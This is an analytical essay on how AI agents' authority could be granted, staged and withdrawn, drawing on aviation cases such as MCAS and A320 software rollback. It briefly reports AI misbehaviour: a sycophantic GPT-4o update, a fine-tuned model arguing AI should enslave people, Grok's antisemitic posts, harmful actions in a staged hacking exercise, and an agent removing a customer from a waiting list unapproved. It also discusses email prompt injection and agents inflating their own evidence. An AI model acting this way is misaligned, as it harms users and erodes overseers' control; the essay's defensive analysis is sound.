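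FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight, so airlines gave up some of that protection when they went back to the older software. EASA's 2026 directive lets airlines install later versions that Airbus approves, which could include a corrected update. It also requires them to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft, since changing the software can change what pilots need to know.

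### How MCAS gained authority

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system's authority grew faster than the evidence that it was safe. This account draws on the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators and on American reviews by the NTSB, the Department of Transportation's inspector general and a House committee.

On the 737 MAX, cables still connect the pilots' controls to the hydraulics for the main control surfaces, so it is not a full fly-by-wire aircraft. But a function called MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted farther forward, made the nose rise too easily at high angles of attack.

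MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In early 2016, flight tests convinced Boeing that the plane needed MCAS at low speed too, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition for low speeds, so a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS.

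The limit also applied only to each activation. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer and the false reading continued, MCAS could act again five seconds later. If they didn't correct it enough each time, a few activations could move the stabilizer much farther than 2.5 degrees. A limit of $500 per refund has the same loophole if an agent can issue ten refunds to one customer.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It kept that rating after the change, assuming that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the false sensor reading, which sets off several other alarms at the same time. According to the inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification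 engineers did not.

MCAS still had the same name and purpose, which may have made the change look smaller than it was. Evidence that pilots could handle a movement of 0.6 degrees did not show that they could handle repeated movements of 2.5 degrees with alarms sounding. False readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

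### A qualified tool in a new setting

Aviation also has a rule for cases where only the surroundings change. Engineers use software tools to build and test aircraft software. Before they can rely on a tool in place of their own checks, they must qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that job. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers what happens when they want to use the tool again. Zietsman describes its three cases:

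| What has changed | Whether the old qualification holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It holds |
| Only the setting | It holds if the applicant shows that the new setting is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Engineers work out what the change affects and requalify those parts |

If the applicant, the company seeking approval, cannot show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one, the tool is no longer accepted, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The size of the change does not determine whether the tool is still accepted. If a tool compares test results with expected values, a new color scheme for its screen should not affect the comparisons, but moving the tool to a computer that rounds numbers differently could turn a failed test into a pass.

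Companies often assume the opposite about AI agents, that old evidence holds until something goes wrong. Zietsman proposes applying DO-330's default to the instructions that govern an agent. Each set would list the events that invalidate it, a date on which it expires anyway, and the person responsible for rechecking it.

This proposal is sensible but harder to apply to agents. A tool for testing aircraft software has written requirements that can be checked against its new setting, whereas an office agent's surroundings change with every email. If each unfamiliar email ended the agent's approval, nobody could use it. A company could instead end approval only for a few changes it can detect, such as a new language, group of customers or source of data. A new file format should also count, since a different image format made the kidney model in the silent trial useless.

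### What changes in an AI agent

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Model update | Tasks the old model did well, as well as its known mistakes |
| New tool | What the agent can do by combining it with the tools it already has |
| Edited instructions | Behavior that the edit was not supposed to affect |
| New users | Requests that earlier users never made, including attempts at fraud |

Model updates can have effects their developers do not expect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering and too ready to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to reverse it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior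 was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

Even narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example by arguing that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary use. Still, the result shows that testing only the skill an update targets is not enough.

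Instructions can alter an agent's behavior as much as training. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault and blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. The change had been live for 16 hours. One of the instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A company that reran its tests only after model updates would have missed this change.

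A model can also get worse when neither its training nor its instructions have changed. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its routine tests had not detected the decline users were reporting. Companies that use a model over the internet therefore have reason to run a small, fixed set of tests every day, even if the developer has announced no update.

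Some changes seem to improve safety. In Anthropic's staged hacking exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5, though they knew it was simulated. A test result for one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, whichever is safer.

A product update can also change an agent's authority, as when Anthropic made its classifier the default in Claude Code. A company that had tested the agent with an engineer approving each command would have had to test it again, even if the model had not changed.

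### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA, the US regulator for medical devices, has a way to avoid a new application for every update. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends three parts:

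- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results an update has to achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. If an update found only 93%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. If the FDA had authorized the program only for adults, the manufacturer would need a new application to extend it to children.

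Such a plan gives the manufacturer good reason to decide what counts as a failed update before it has spent money on one. But the plan can cover only changes someone foresaw, and its tests may leave out the property that matters. For example, the April update to GPT-4o would have passed under a plan with no test for flattery.

Another difficulty with general-purpose agents is that one company changes the model and another depends on it. The developer can't know that an update has made the agent slightly worse at reading a particular insurer's claim forms. The insurer could write its own plan, listing which tests to run after a model update, a new tool or an edit to the instructions, and which results would stop the change. The developer would need to give the insurer advance notice and let it keep using the old model while it ran the tests.

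### Whether to update or wait

Full retesting after every update may be impossible. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and its developer updates the model every month. Each version completes only 1,000 tasks, so by the rule of three, the developer can't show that its failure rate is below 0.3%, even if it never fails.

Staying on an old version has its own risks. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that U.S. airlines have for years avoided the latest flight-management software, which guides the aircraft along its route. They preferred a version almost a decade old because the newer ones had so many glitches. One glitch, described in CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, could disengage the automatic guidance during an aborted landing. The FAA decided in October 2026 that it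 was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and get clear indications.

The airlines' choice to keep the old version looks reasonable, since they knew its faults and their pilots had learned to work with them. It would be a worse choice for software that attackers are trying to break, because an old version's weaknesses become better known over time. The airlines also can't keep the old version forever, because the newest models of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, rely on the latest software.

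A middle course is to keep some of the old evidence and test the update for the ways in which it might be worse. Suppose the old version's record supports a limit of one forbidden deletion in 10,000 tasks. The company is 95% confident that an update has not made this worse, but if it has, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100:

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 1,700

Now suppose the new version completes 3,000 realistic tests without attempting a forbidden deletion. If the company takes the rule of three's limit of 1 in 1,000 as the new worst case, the result is:

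0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 6,900

The company has recovered much of the original assurance with 3,000 tests instead of the 30,000 it would need to start again from nothing. These numbers are only illustrative, and the 95% is the hardest to support. A company could estimate it from how often past updates made the agent worse, but most will have seen too few updates to do this reliably. After a complete change of model, it would be safer to assume that little of the old evidence applies.

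Releasing an update gradually also limits how many people a fault can affect at once. If Airbus had put L104 on 60 aircraft instead of about 6,000, a fault this rare would probably have taken 100 times as long to appear. But when it did, only 60 aircraft would have been flying with the update while Airbus looked for the cause, and airlines would have had only those to change back. The rest of the fleet would also have waited longer for the update's new protection. For an AI agent, a company can send 1% of tasks to the new version and the rest to the old one. This is a good way to find common faults, and it keeps the old version running in case the company needs to go back.

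### Withdrawing authority

Regulators treated the A320 and the 737 MAX very differently after the first sign of trouble. EASA acted 29 days after the JetBlue flight, although nobody had died and the cause was still unproven. After the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabilizer but let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

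One difference was that airlines could return an A320 to its earlier software between flights, but the MAX had no earlier version of MCAS to go back to. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once for each high-angle event, and never to move the stabilizer so far that pilots could not counter it with the control column. The disruption of a grounding doesn't excuse the delay, but regulators and companies will find it easier to withdraw authority early if they have prepared a less disruptive way to do it.

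A company that rents a model may not be able to go back to the previous version, because developers eventually retire old ones. Even if the old version is still available, it may not work well with instructions rewritten for the new one. The company should therefore try going back before it needs to, just as it should test its backups. Going back will not undo what the new version has already done, so someone also has to review its actions.

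If there is no earlier version to return to, the company can keep the current software and reduce the agent's authority. It can remove the agent's permission to make changes and let it propose them to a person, or restrict it to low-value cases. EASA did something similar when it let airlines fly unmodified A320s to a workshop without passengers. Reducing the agent's authority works only if enough people are available to take over the decisions, and if someone on duty can remove the permissions without waiting for a meeting.

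Withdrawing authority should also require weaker evidence than granting it. One unexplained deletion is a good reason to suspend an agent's permission to delete while engineers look for the cause, even though it is not enough to estimate the agent's failure rate. Some suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary. If this happens often, people will be tempted to ignore the rule, so the company should record how many suspensions were justified and adjust what triggers them.

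## Does the comparison with aviation hold?

Aviation's ways of granting and withdrawing authority are worth copying only if they worked for aircraft and if agents resemble aircraft systems in the ways that matter. The argument for copying them has five premises:

1. Moving in stages made fly-by-wire safe.
2. AI agents are enough like flight computers.
3. Evidence from one stage predicts what will happen at the next.
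4. Somebody has the power to withhold authority.
5. Waiting for evidence does less harm than going ahead without it.

Some writers on AI regulation accept much of this. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes numerical limits on how often an AI system may fail, and cites aircraft software as proof that such limits are possible. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats aviation as an example of how a mature safety regime handles autonomous systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more cautious. It compares AI with finance, medicines and aviation, and finds only partial lessons in each. It cites Vermeer, who reached a similar conclusion about the rules for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

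### Did moving in stages make fly-by-wire safe?

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations, the fourth of which uses fly-by-wire. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. The table gives fatal accidents per million flights, as ten-year averages.

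| Generation | Main change | All fatal accidents | Loss of control in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Loss of control was the most common kind of fatal accident over the past 20 years. Fly-by-wire computers can prevent some of these accidents by blocking commands that would stall the aircraft. The zero in the table covers only the last ten years, so it leaves out Air France flight 447. Airbus calculates that, over the period since 1958, generation 4's loss-of-control rate was 91% lower than generation 3's.

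Fly-by-wire doesn't account for all of this improvement. The loss-of-control rate was already about 82% lower in generation 3 than in generation 2, and neither had fly-by-wire. The generation 2 figures also seem to date from about 2008, when those aircraft last made more than a million flights a year, so they don't reflect the many years of better training and air traffic control since then. Engines became more reliable, and airlines that can afford good maintenance probably fly more of the newer aircraft. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

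Two of Airbus's choices also slightly favor generation 4. It counts the 737 MAX as generation 3, which is defensible because cables still connect the pilots to the main controls. It leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

Still, the pattern suggests the technology helped. Between generations 3 and 4, the rate of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, fell by 60%. The rate of loss of control, which the computers' protections directly address, fell by much more.

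But these figures don't show whether introducing fly-by-wire in stages helped, because every manufacturer tested its fly-by-wire airliners for years before carrying passengers, which leaves no unstaged group for comparison. The F-8 itself skipped the stage of flying with a mechanical backup. The faults that engineers found before any passengers were on board, such as the F-8's unreliable computers and its oscillations, are better evidence for stages.

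*Bounding the Black Box* adds that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "failure" presumably means only that the software departed from its specification. That would exclude MCAS, which did what Boeing had specified even though the specification was dangerous.

The stages also look more orderly now than they did at the time. Tomayko wrote the F-8's history for NASA decades later, knowing the project had succeeded. The number of computers in Phase II depended partly on Shuttle money, and they were far less reliable than IBM had predicted. In Sweden, the fly-by-wire Gripen fighter crashed on a test landing in 1989 and at an air display over Stockholm in 1993, both times after pilot-induced oscillations.

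An improvised sequence can still work if people stop when something goes wrong. The F-8 team suspended flights in 1976 after a single computer failure. That willingness to stop is probably more important to copy than the exact order of the stages.

Aviation's way of learning from accidents may matter just as much. *Beyond Training* considers incident reporting the most useful part of the comparison. It cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to set up independent investigators and to separate incident reports under the EU's AI Act from legal liability, which would give people less reason to hide mistakes. AI has little of this yet. A French public body investigated the loss of Air France flight 447, but most of what the public knows about Claude Mythos 5's malicious package comes from Anthropic.

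### Flight computers, autopilots and new professionals

A fly-by-wire control law is a fixed formula, and the pilot decides where the aircraft should go. An AI agent works out for itself what to do, and its developer can't list in advance everything it might try. Even Zietsman, who wants AI governance to borrow from aviation, accepts that DO-178C, aviation's software standard, doesn't work for AI systems themselves.

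Flight computers sometimes overrule the pilot. If a pilot pulls an A320's stick all the way back, the computers normally hold the aircraft short of a stall. But engineers chose that limit, and pilots learn about it in training. An agent's user may find out what the agent decided only by reading its log.

An autopilot is a closer match, because the pilot gives it a goal, such as a height or a heading, and the autopilot works out the control movements. This comparison suits an agent with a narrow task, such as keeping a warehouse's stock above a set level. It fails when there are many ways to reach the goal. An autopilot set to climb can only climb, but an agent told to cut a company's computing bill could shut down idle machines, cancel a backup service or move customer data to a cheaper supplier.

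An AI agent doing open-ended work is probably best compared to a newly qualified professional. A hospital can't predict what a new doctor will do in every situation and has no specification to check the doctor against, so it relies on exams, supervised practice and a gradual increase in responsibility. Utah's phased trial of Doctronic's system works much the same way.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, took this idea literally. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives trainee controllers a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. The researchers adapted the course for machines and examined two prototypes, neither of which is a language model. Hawk follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon searches for good flight paths by repeatedly adjusting them.

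The exam used three half-hour exercises that the researchers had kept hidden from the agents' developers, just as the college hides its exam exercises from students. An instructor watched each exercise and graded the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then read the instructors' reports and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each area. To pass, the agent had to be satisfactory in all four. Both prototypes were still in development, and the researchers used them partly to test the exam itself.

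An exam like this can reveal faults that a count of collisions would miss. Trainee controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart or 1,000 feet apart in height, and they learn to give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if they say nothing more. An instructor would mark down an agent that avoided collisions in a test by making constant last-minute corrections. Making each step safe even if no other follows would also be valuable in an agent that moves customer records, because someone could then stop it at any moment without losing data.

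But exams reveal less about a machine than about a person. Examiners can usually assume that a trainee who handles a difficult exercise also understands simpler things that nobody tested, but they can't safely assume this about an agent. For now, Carvell and colleagues' machine exam also omits communication and human factors, such as how a trainee copes with mistakes.

A human professional can lose a license and can make only so many mistakes in a day. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, they can all make the same mistake in one afternoon. In this respect, the copies are more like a fleet of A320s with the same software, and the company needs a way to recall them all at once.

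### Open-ended tasks and attackers

The physics of flight is the same on a test flight as on a passenger flight, which helps engineers predict one from the other. But an agent moving to its next stage may encounter requests, documents and customers unlike any it has handled before. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even though the tool had only one narrow task and nobody was trying to fool it, it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals after looking accurate in internal tests.

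Open-ended work is harder still to test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced. A company that tests an agent mainly on automatically marked tasks may learn little about how well it does the rest of the job.

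Attackers cause a different problem. An agent that reads email may receive a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward the company's invoices to a stranger. Suppose one in 10,000 varied messages of this kind would fool the agent. A company that received 100 of them a month, chosen at random, would expect a failure about once in eight years. But an attacker with access to the same model can try out messages in private first. The chance of finding at least one that works in n attempts is:

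1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The attacker's chance of at least one success reaches 95% at about 30,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the company would need the same number of tests without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to every company that uses the agent. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because they can learn from each failed attempt what to try next.

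Airbus's accident figures exclude sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide, so they don't measure how well aircraft cope with people who mean harm. Aircraft also face this problem. *Controlling Aircraft* (2023), an SAE report on the gradual withdrawal of people from aircraft operation, raises cyber threats as one concern.

Narrowing the task until the next stage resembles the last can still let evidence carry over, as when Utah limited Doctronic to renewals. Engineers can also design for the worst case instead of the average one. *Assured autonomy* notes that other road users may behave strategically or make mistakes, and recommends controllers that stay safe under the least favorable conditions within a defined range. That range is hard to define because attackers look for whatever the designers left out.

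Against attackers, limits on an agent's permissions, such as a list of approved suppliers that it can't edit, are more dependable than test results.

### Who can withhold authority

An airline can't carry passengers on a new model of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design by issuing a type certificate, whereas most AI agents need no such approval. The regulator can also ground the aircraft later, as happened with the 737 MAX.

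The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using this system as a basis for mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks government scrutiny and damage to its reputation. But the review concerns hacking, which has little to do with whether a company should let an agent pay its invoices.

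On September 29, leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law.

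Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That could remove some local protections, so the draft's effect on safety would depend on how willing federal officials were to use their new power.

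The EU's AI Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, officials in Brussels have been able to demand access to leading models, though *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) notes how few people they have to evaluate them. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These powers don't amount to a type certificate, and for most of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, the 2024 text lets the maker do its own assessment before sale.

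China's 2023 rules require a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence public opinion. This is a form of approval, but it mainly concerns what a chatbot writes, not which actions an agent may take.

Approval is more common in fields that already had a regulator. A program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans needs FDA authorization in the United States, and Doctronic needed an exception to Utah's rules. An agent that deletes records or pays suppliers usually needs only its owner's permission.

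Even with a strict check on models, owners would still have to decide how much authority to give their agents. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design and the conditions in which it may fly, but an official who reviews a general-purpose model can't know that an insurer will later let it settle claims. The insurer controls the agent's accounts and permissions, so it is usually best placed to withhold authority.

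The insurer may also be under pressure to cut testing short. If a rival's agents settle claims in minutes, another six months of testing could lose the insurer a lot of business. Aircraft makers face similar pressure, but none of them can start deliveries early by skipping certification. A common rule would likewise stop insurers from gaining an advantage by testing less.

However, certification doesn't remove commercial pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on the 737 MAX crashes to warn against letting manufacturers certify their own products. In 2020 Congress passed a law that limited the practice and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The paper concludes that AI auditors must be independent of the companies they examine. Independence will be difficult for the auditors in the September accord if the companies choose and pay them and can replace them.

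*Frontier AI Auditing* also points out that air travel depends commercially on safety, since far fewer people would fly if it were dangerous. Companies that run agents may have a weaker incentive to make them safe. The victims of an airline crash are mostly the airline's customers, and crashes are widely reported. Someone whose data an agent leaks may never have dealt with the company that runs it, and may never learn of the leak.

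### What waiting costs

Delay harms people too. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills while waiting for an appointment would have been better off with a reliable agent. If Waymo's analysis of its crash record is right, keeping its driverless cars off the road would leave more people injured. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can say which crashes a driverless car would have avoided.

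Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to driverless cars and bans on legal advice from AI as examples of resistance that holds back progress. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating existing institutions as fixed and making their preservation a goal in itself. When someone points out that clinical trials will delay new drugs however quickly AI discovers them, they want to ask whether drug testing could be faster. A company testing an agent could similarly look for quicker ways to gather evidence, such as recording outcomes automatically, before it considers accepting less evidence.

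They also expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, staging may delay adoption less than it seems to. A hospital needs months to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before it can rely on an agent, and it can gather evidence during those months. But their view is also a reason to start early, because an organization can't learn to work with agents without using them.

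Staging lets an organization start using an agent early, on a limited scale. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly errors are found. Suppose an insurer's agent could handle 10,000 claims a month, and a hidden fault would make it wrongly reject 1% of them. If customers complained at once, the insurer would discover the fault after about 100 claims, whether it gave the agent all the claims or only a tenth. Finding the fault would take three days in the smaller trial instead of seven hours, but the same number of customers would be harmed.

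If complaints took two months to arrive, the trial would make a large difference:

full launch: 10,000 × 2 × 1% = 200 wrong rejections

trial with a tenth of the claims: 1,000 × 2 × 1% = 20 wrong rejections

The trial would prevent 180 wrong rejections but leave 18,000 customers with the slower human service. If the insurer thought there was an even chance of such a fault, the trial would prevent 90 wrong rejections on average. It would then be worth the delay if a wrong rejection was more than 200 times as bad as a slow answer. Wrongly rejecting a claim for urgent surgery could easily be that much worse, though a slow answer might also be dangerous. Wrongly rejecting a claim for a lost suitcase might not be, especially if the customer could appeal.

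## What an AI agent could be required to show at each step

An insurer that starts by giving an AI agent a tenth of its claims has to decide which results would justify giving it the rest. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such decisions, and governments published advice on them in 2026. These sources give more guidance on who should decide and what should cancel an approval than on how many successful cases are enough.

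### Autonomy levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. Its example is a hypothetical agent that helps someone study how generative AI has affected the US economy, using the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports |
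| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

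Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each step. They propose "autonomy certificates" to tell others which level of autonomy the developer chose. A certificate would state the highest level allowed for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and working environment.

An outside body would issue the certificate, and the paper suggests a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would hand over a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent will not act above the stated level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own private tests before deciding. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, though minor updates might go through faster.

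The paper also sketches a test called an assisted evaluation. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If it falls short, a person gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, then more help each round until it reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the test or of the certificates.

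The test as sketched measures how much help an agent needs, but a certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without asking. An incompetent agent that never asks for anything would fail the first round and might be placed at Level 3, yet in real use it would still act without asking and make mistakes. A better test would give the agent chances to act without permission and count how often it took them.

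The levels also cover only an agent's autonomy, not which actions it can take, so an agent that searches a library catalog and one that moves money could both be at Level 4. The "approver" might not be a person, because the paper's definition of a user includes other AI agents.

### Permissions that follow the evidence

A certificate can go out of date between renewals. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that works out an agent's permissions again whenever something relevant changes. For an agent that trades shares, it would work like this:

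1. The principal, meaning the person or organization the agent acts for, sets a ceiling, such as $30,000 per order.
2. The system records current conditions, including the agent's model and tools and the state of the market.
3. It checks each piece of evidence in two ways. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and has not expired. It is applicable if current conditions match the ones it assumes. An evaluation from a calm market is still valid during a crash, but it no longer applies.
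4. The system works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example that the agent can safely trade on its own.
5. A policy turns those claims into permissions, which cover the actions the agent may take, the amounts and the approvals it needs. They can never exceed the ceiling.
6. If the permissions have changed, the system moves to a new "epoch", which is simply a version number. Every approved order carries the number that was current when the system approved it, and a gateway rejects orders with an old number.

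The last step deals with delay. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41, and the market crashes while the order waits in a queue. The agent's limit then falls and epoch 42 begins. Without the epoch number, the old order would still go through.

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved into conditions that the evaluation had not covered. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could no longer place live orders. Both permissions came back when the market returned to normal. In another test, an order approved before such a change never reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's color theme did not affect the permissions, as intended.

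An agent's limits depend as much on the policy as on the evidence. Given the same facts about the unfamiliar market, a cautious policy set the $1,000 limit and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The principal largely decides how cautious the policy should be, although regulators and others can add rules to it.

These tests show only that the program follows its own rules. The tester told the program that the market had become unfamiliar, but in practice something has to detect the change. Somebody also has to list in advance the conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and the team behind the kidney model would probably not have listed the image file format. Shajari acknowledges that finding such unknown dependencies is an unsolved problem.

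The design also allows an agent's authority to grow in stages as evidence comes in from simulation or shadow operation. But the tests covered only cuts in authority and recoveries, so this staged growth, which a company introducing a new agent would need most, is untested.

#### Evidence the agent cannot produce

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, had earlier proposed a similar ceiling, and they explain why evidence should never be able to raise it. An agent often produces the records by which people judge it, such as test results and task histories. If good records could raise the ceiling, a faulty agent, or an attacker who controlled one, could help to justify its own promotion. In their scheme only the user can replace the ceiling:

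active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only what appears in both sets. Below the ceiling, the system can cut permissions freely but can expand them only with evidence. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's actions then stay within the ceiling, however the agent changes. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action that matters, and that no action has effects the monitor doesn't account for. The second assumption is hard to meet because a supplier might change a tool so that a familiar command has a new effect.

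If the agent can produce all the evidence for an expansion, the ceiling is also the only firm limit. For a tighter limit, Zhang and Zhang require something the agent cannot produce, such as a report from an independent evaluator or a new signature from a person.

A second proposed safeguard covers changes in the agent or its task. The user lists in advance the kinds of change that leave the agent's permission in place. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. A coding agent may need this check when it moves from testing a program to releasing it, because its next mistake could reach customers even though the agent's own software hasn't changed.

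### Instructions with an expiry date

Zietsman wants an agent's instruction files to include their own tests and expiry conditions. Zietsman had five AI models score 34 instruction files on a seven-point scale. None of the files included expiry conditions, and 32 scored below 3.5. Zietsman suggests a minimum score of 6 for high-risk uses, which none of the files reached.

The scale comes from PromptQ, the framework Zietsman promotes, and Zietsman admits that finding a gap with the scale does not validate it. There is also no data yet on whether agents with low-scoring instructions fail more often. The finding about expiry is more convincing than the total scores because checking whether a file has an expiry date takes little judgment.

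To pass, a file would have to specify what the reviewer compares the agent's work with and what happens if the work falls short. For an agent that pays refunds, adequate instructions might require a finance clerk to check 50 payments against warehouse records every Monday and suspend the agent if any went to the wrong person. The instructions might also expire on June 30, or sooner if the returns policy changes.

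Zietsman would also have the file state its assumptions, an idea drawn from a collision-avoidance system for drones. The safety argument for that system assumes perfect sensors, so it fails when the sensors are imperfect, even if the software works as designed. Writing down assumptions takes little effort, but somebody still has to keep checking that they hold.

### Official guidance in 2026

The clearest official link between permissions and evidence is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organizations to widen an agent's access and independence in phases, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them.

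The agencies want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person to approve any high-impact action in advance. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges. For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

The guidance sets no error rate or number of trials. The agencies concede that small changes in wording can alter the result of an evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organization that follows the advice must use evaluations it knows are weak to decide how much authority to grant an agent. Keeping agents to low-risk work is a sensible response.

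An action can look trivial and still be hard to undo. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that carried out its user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

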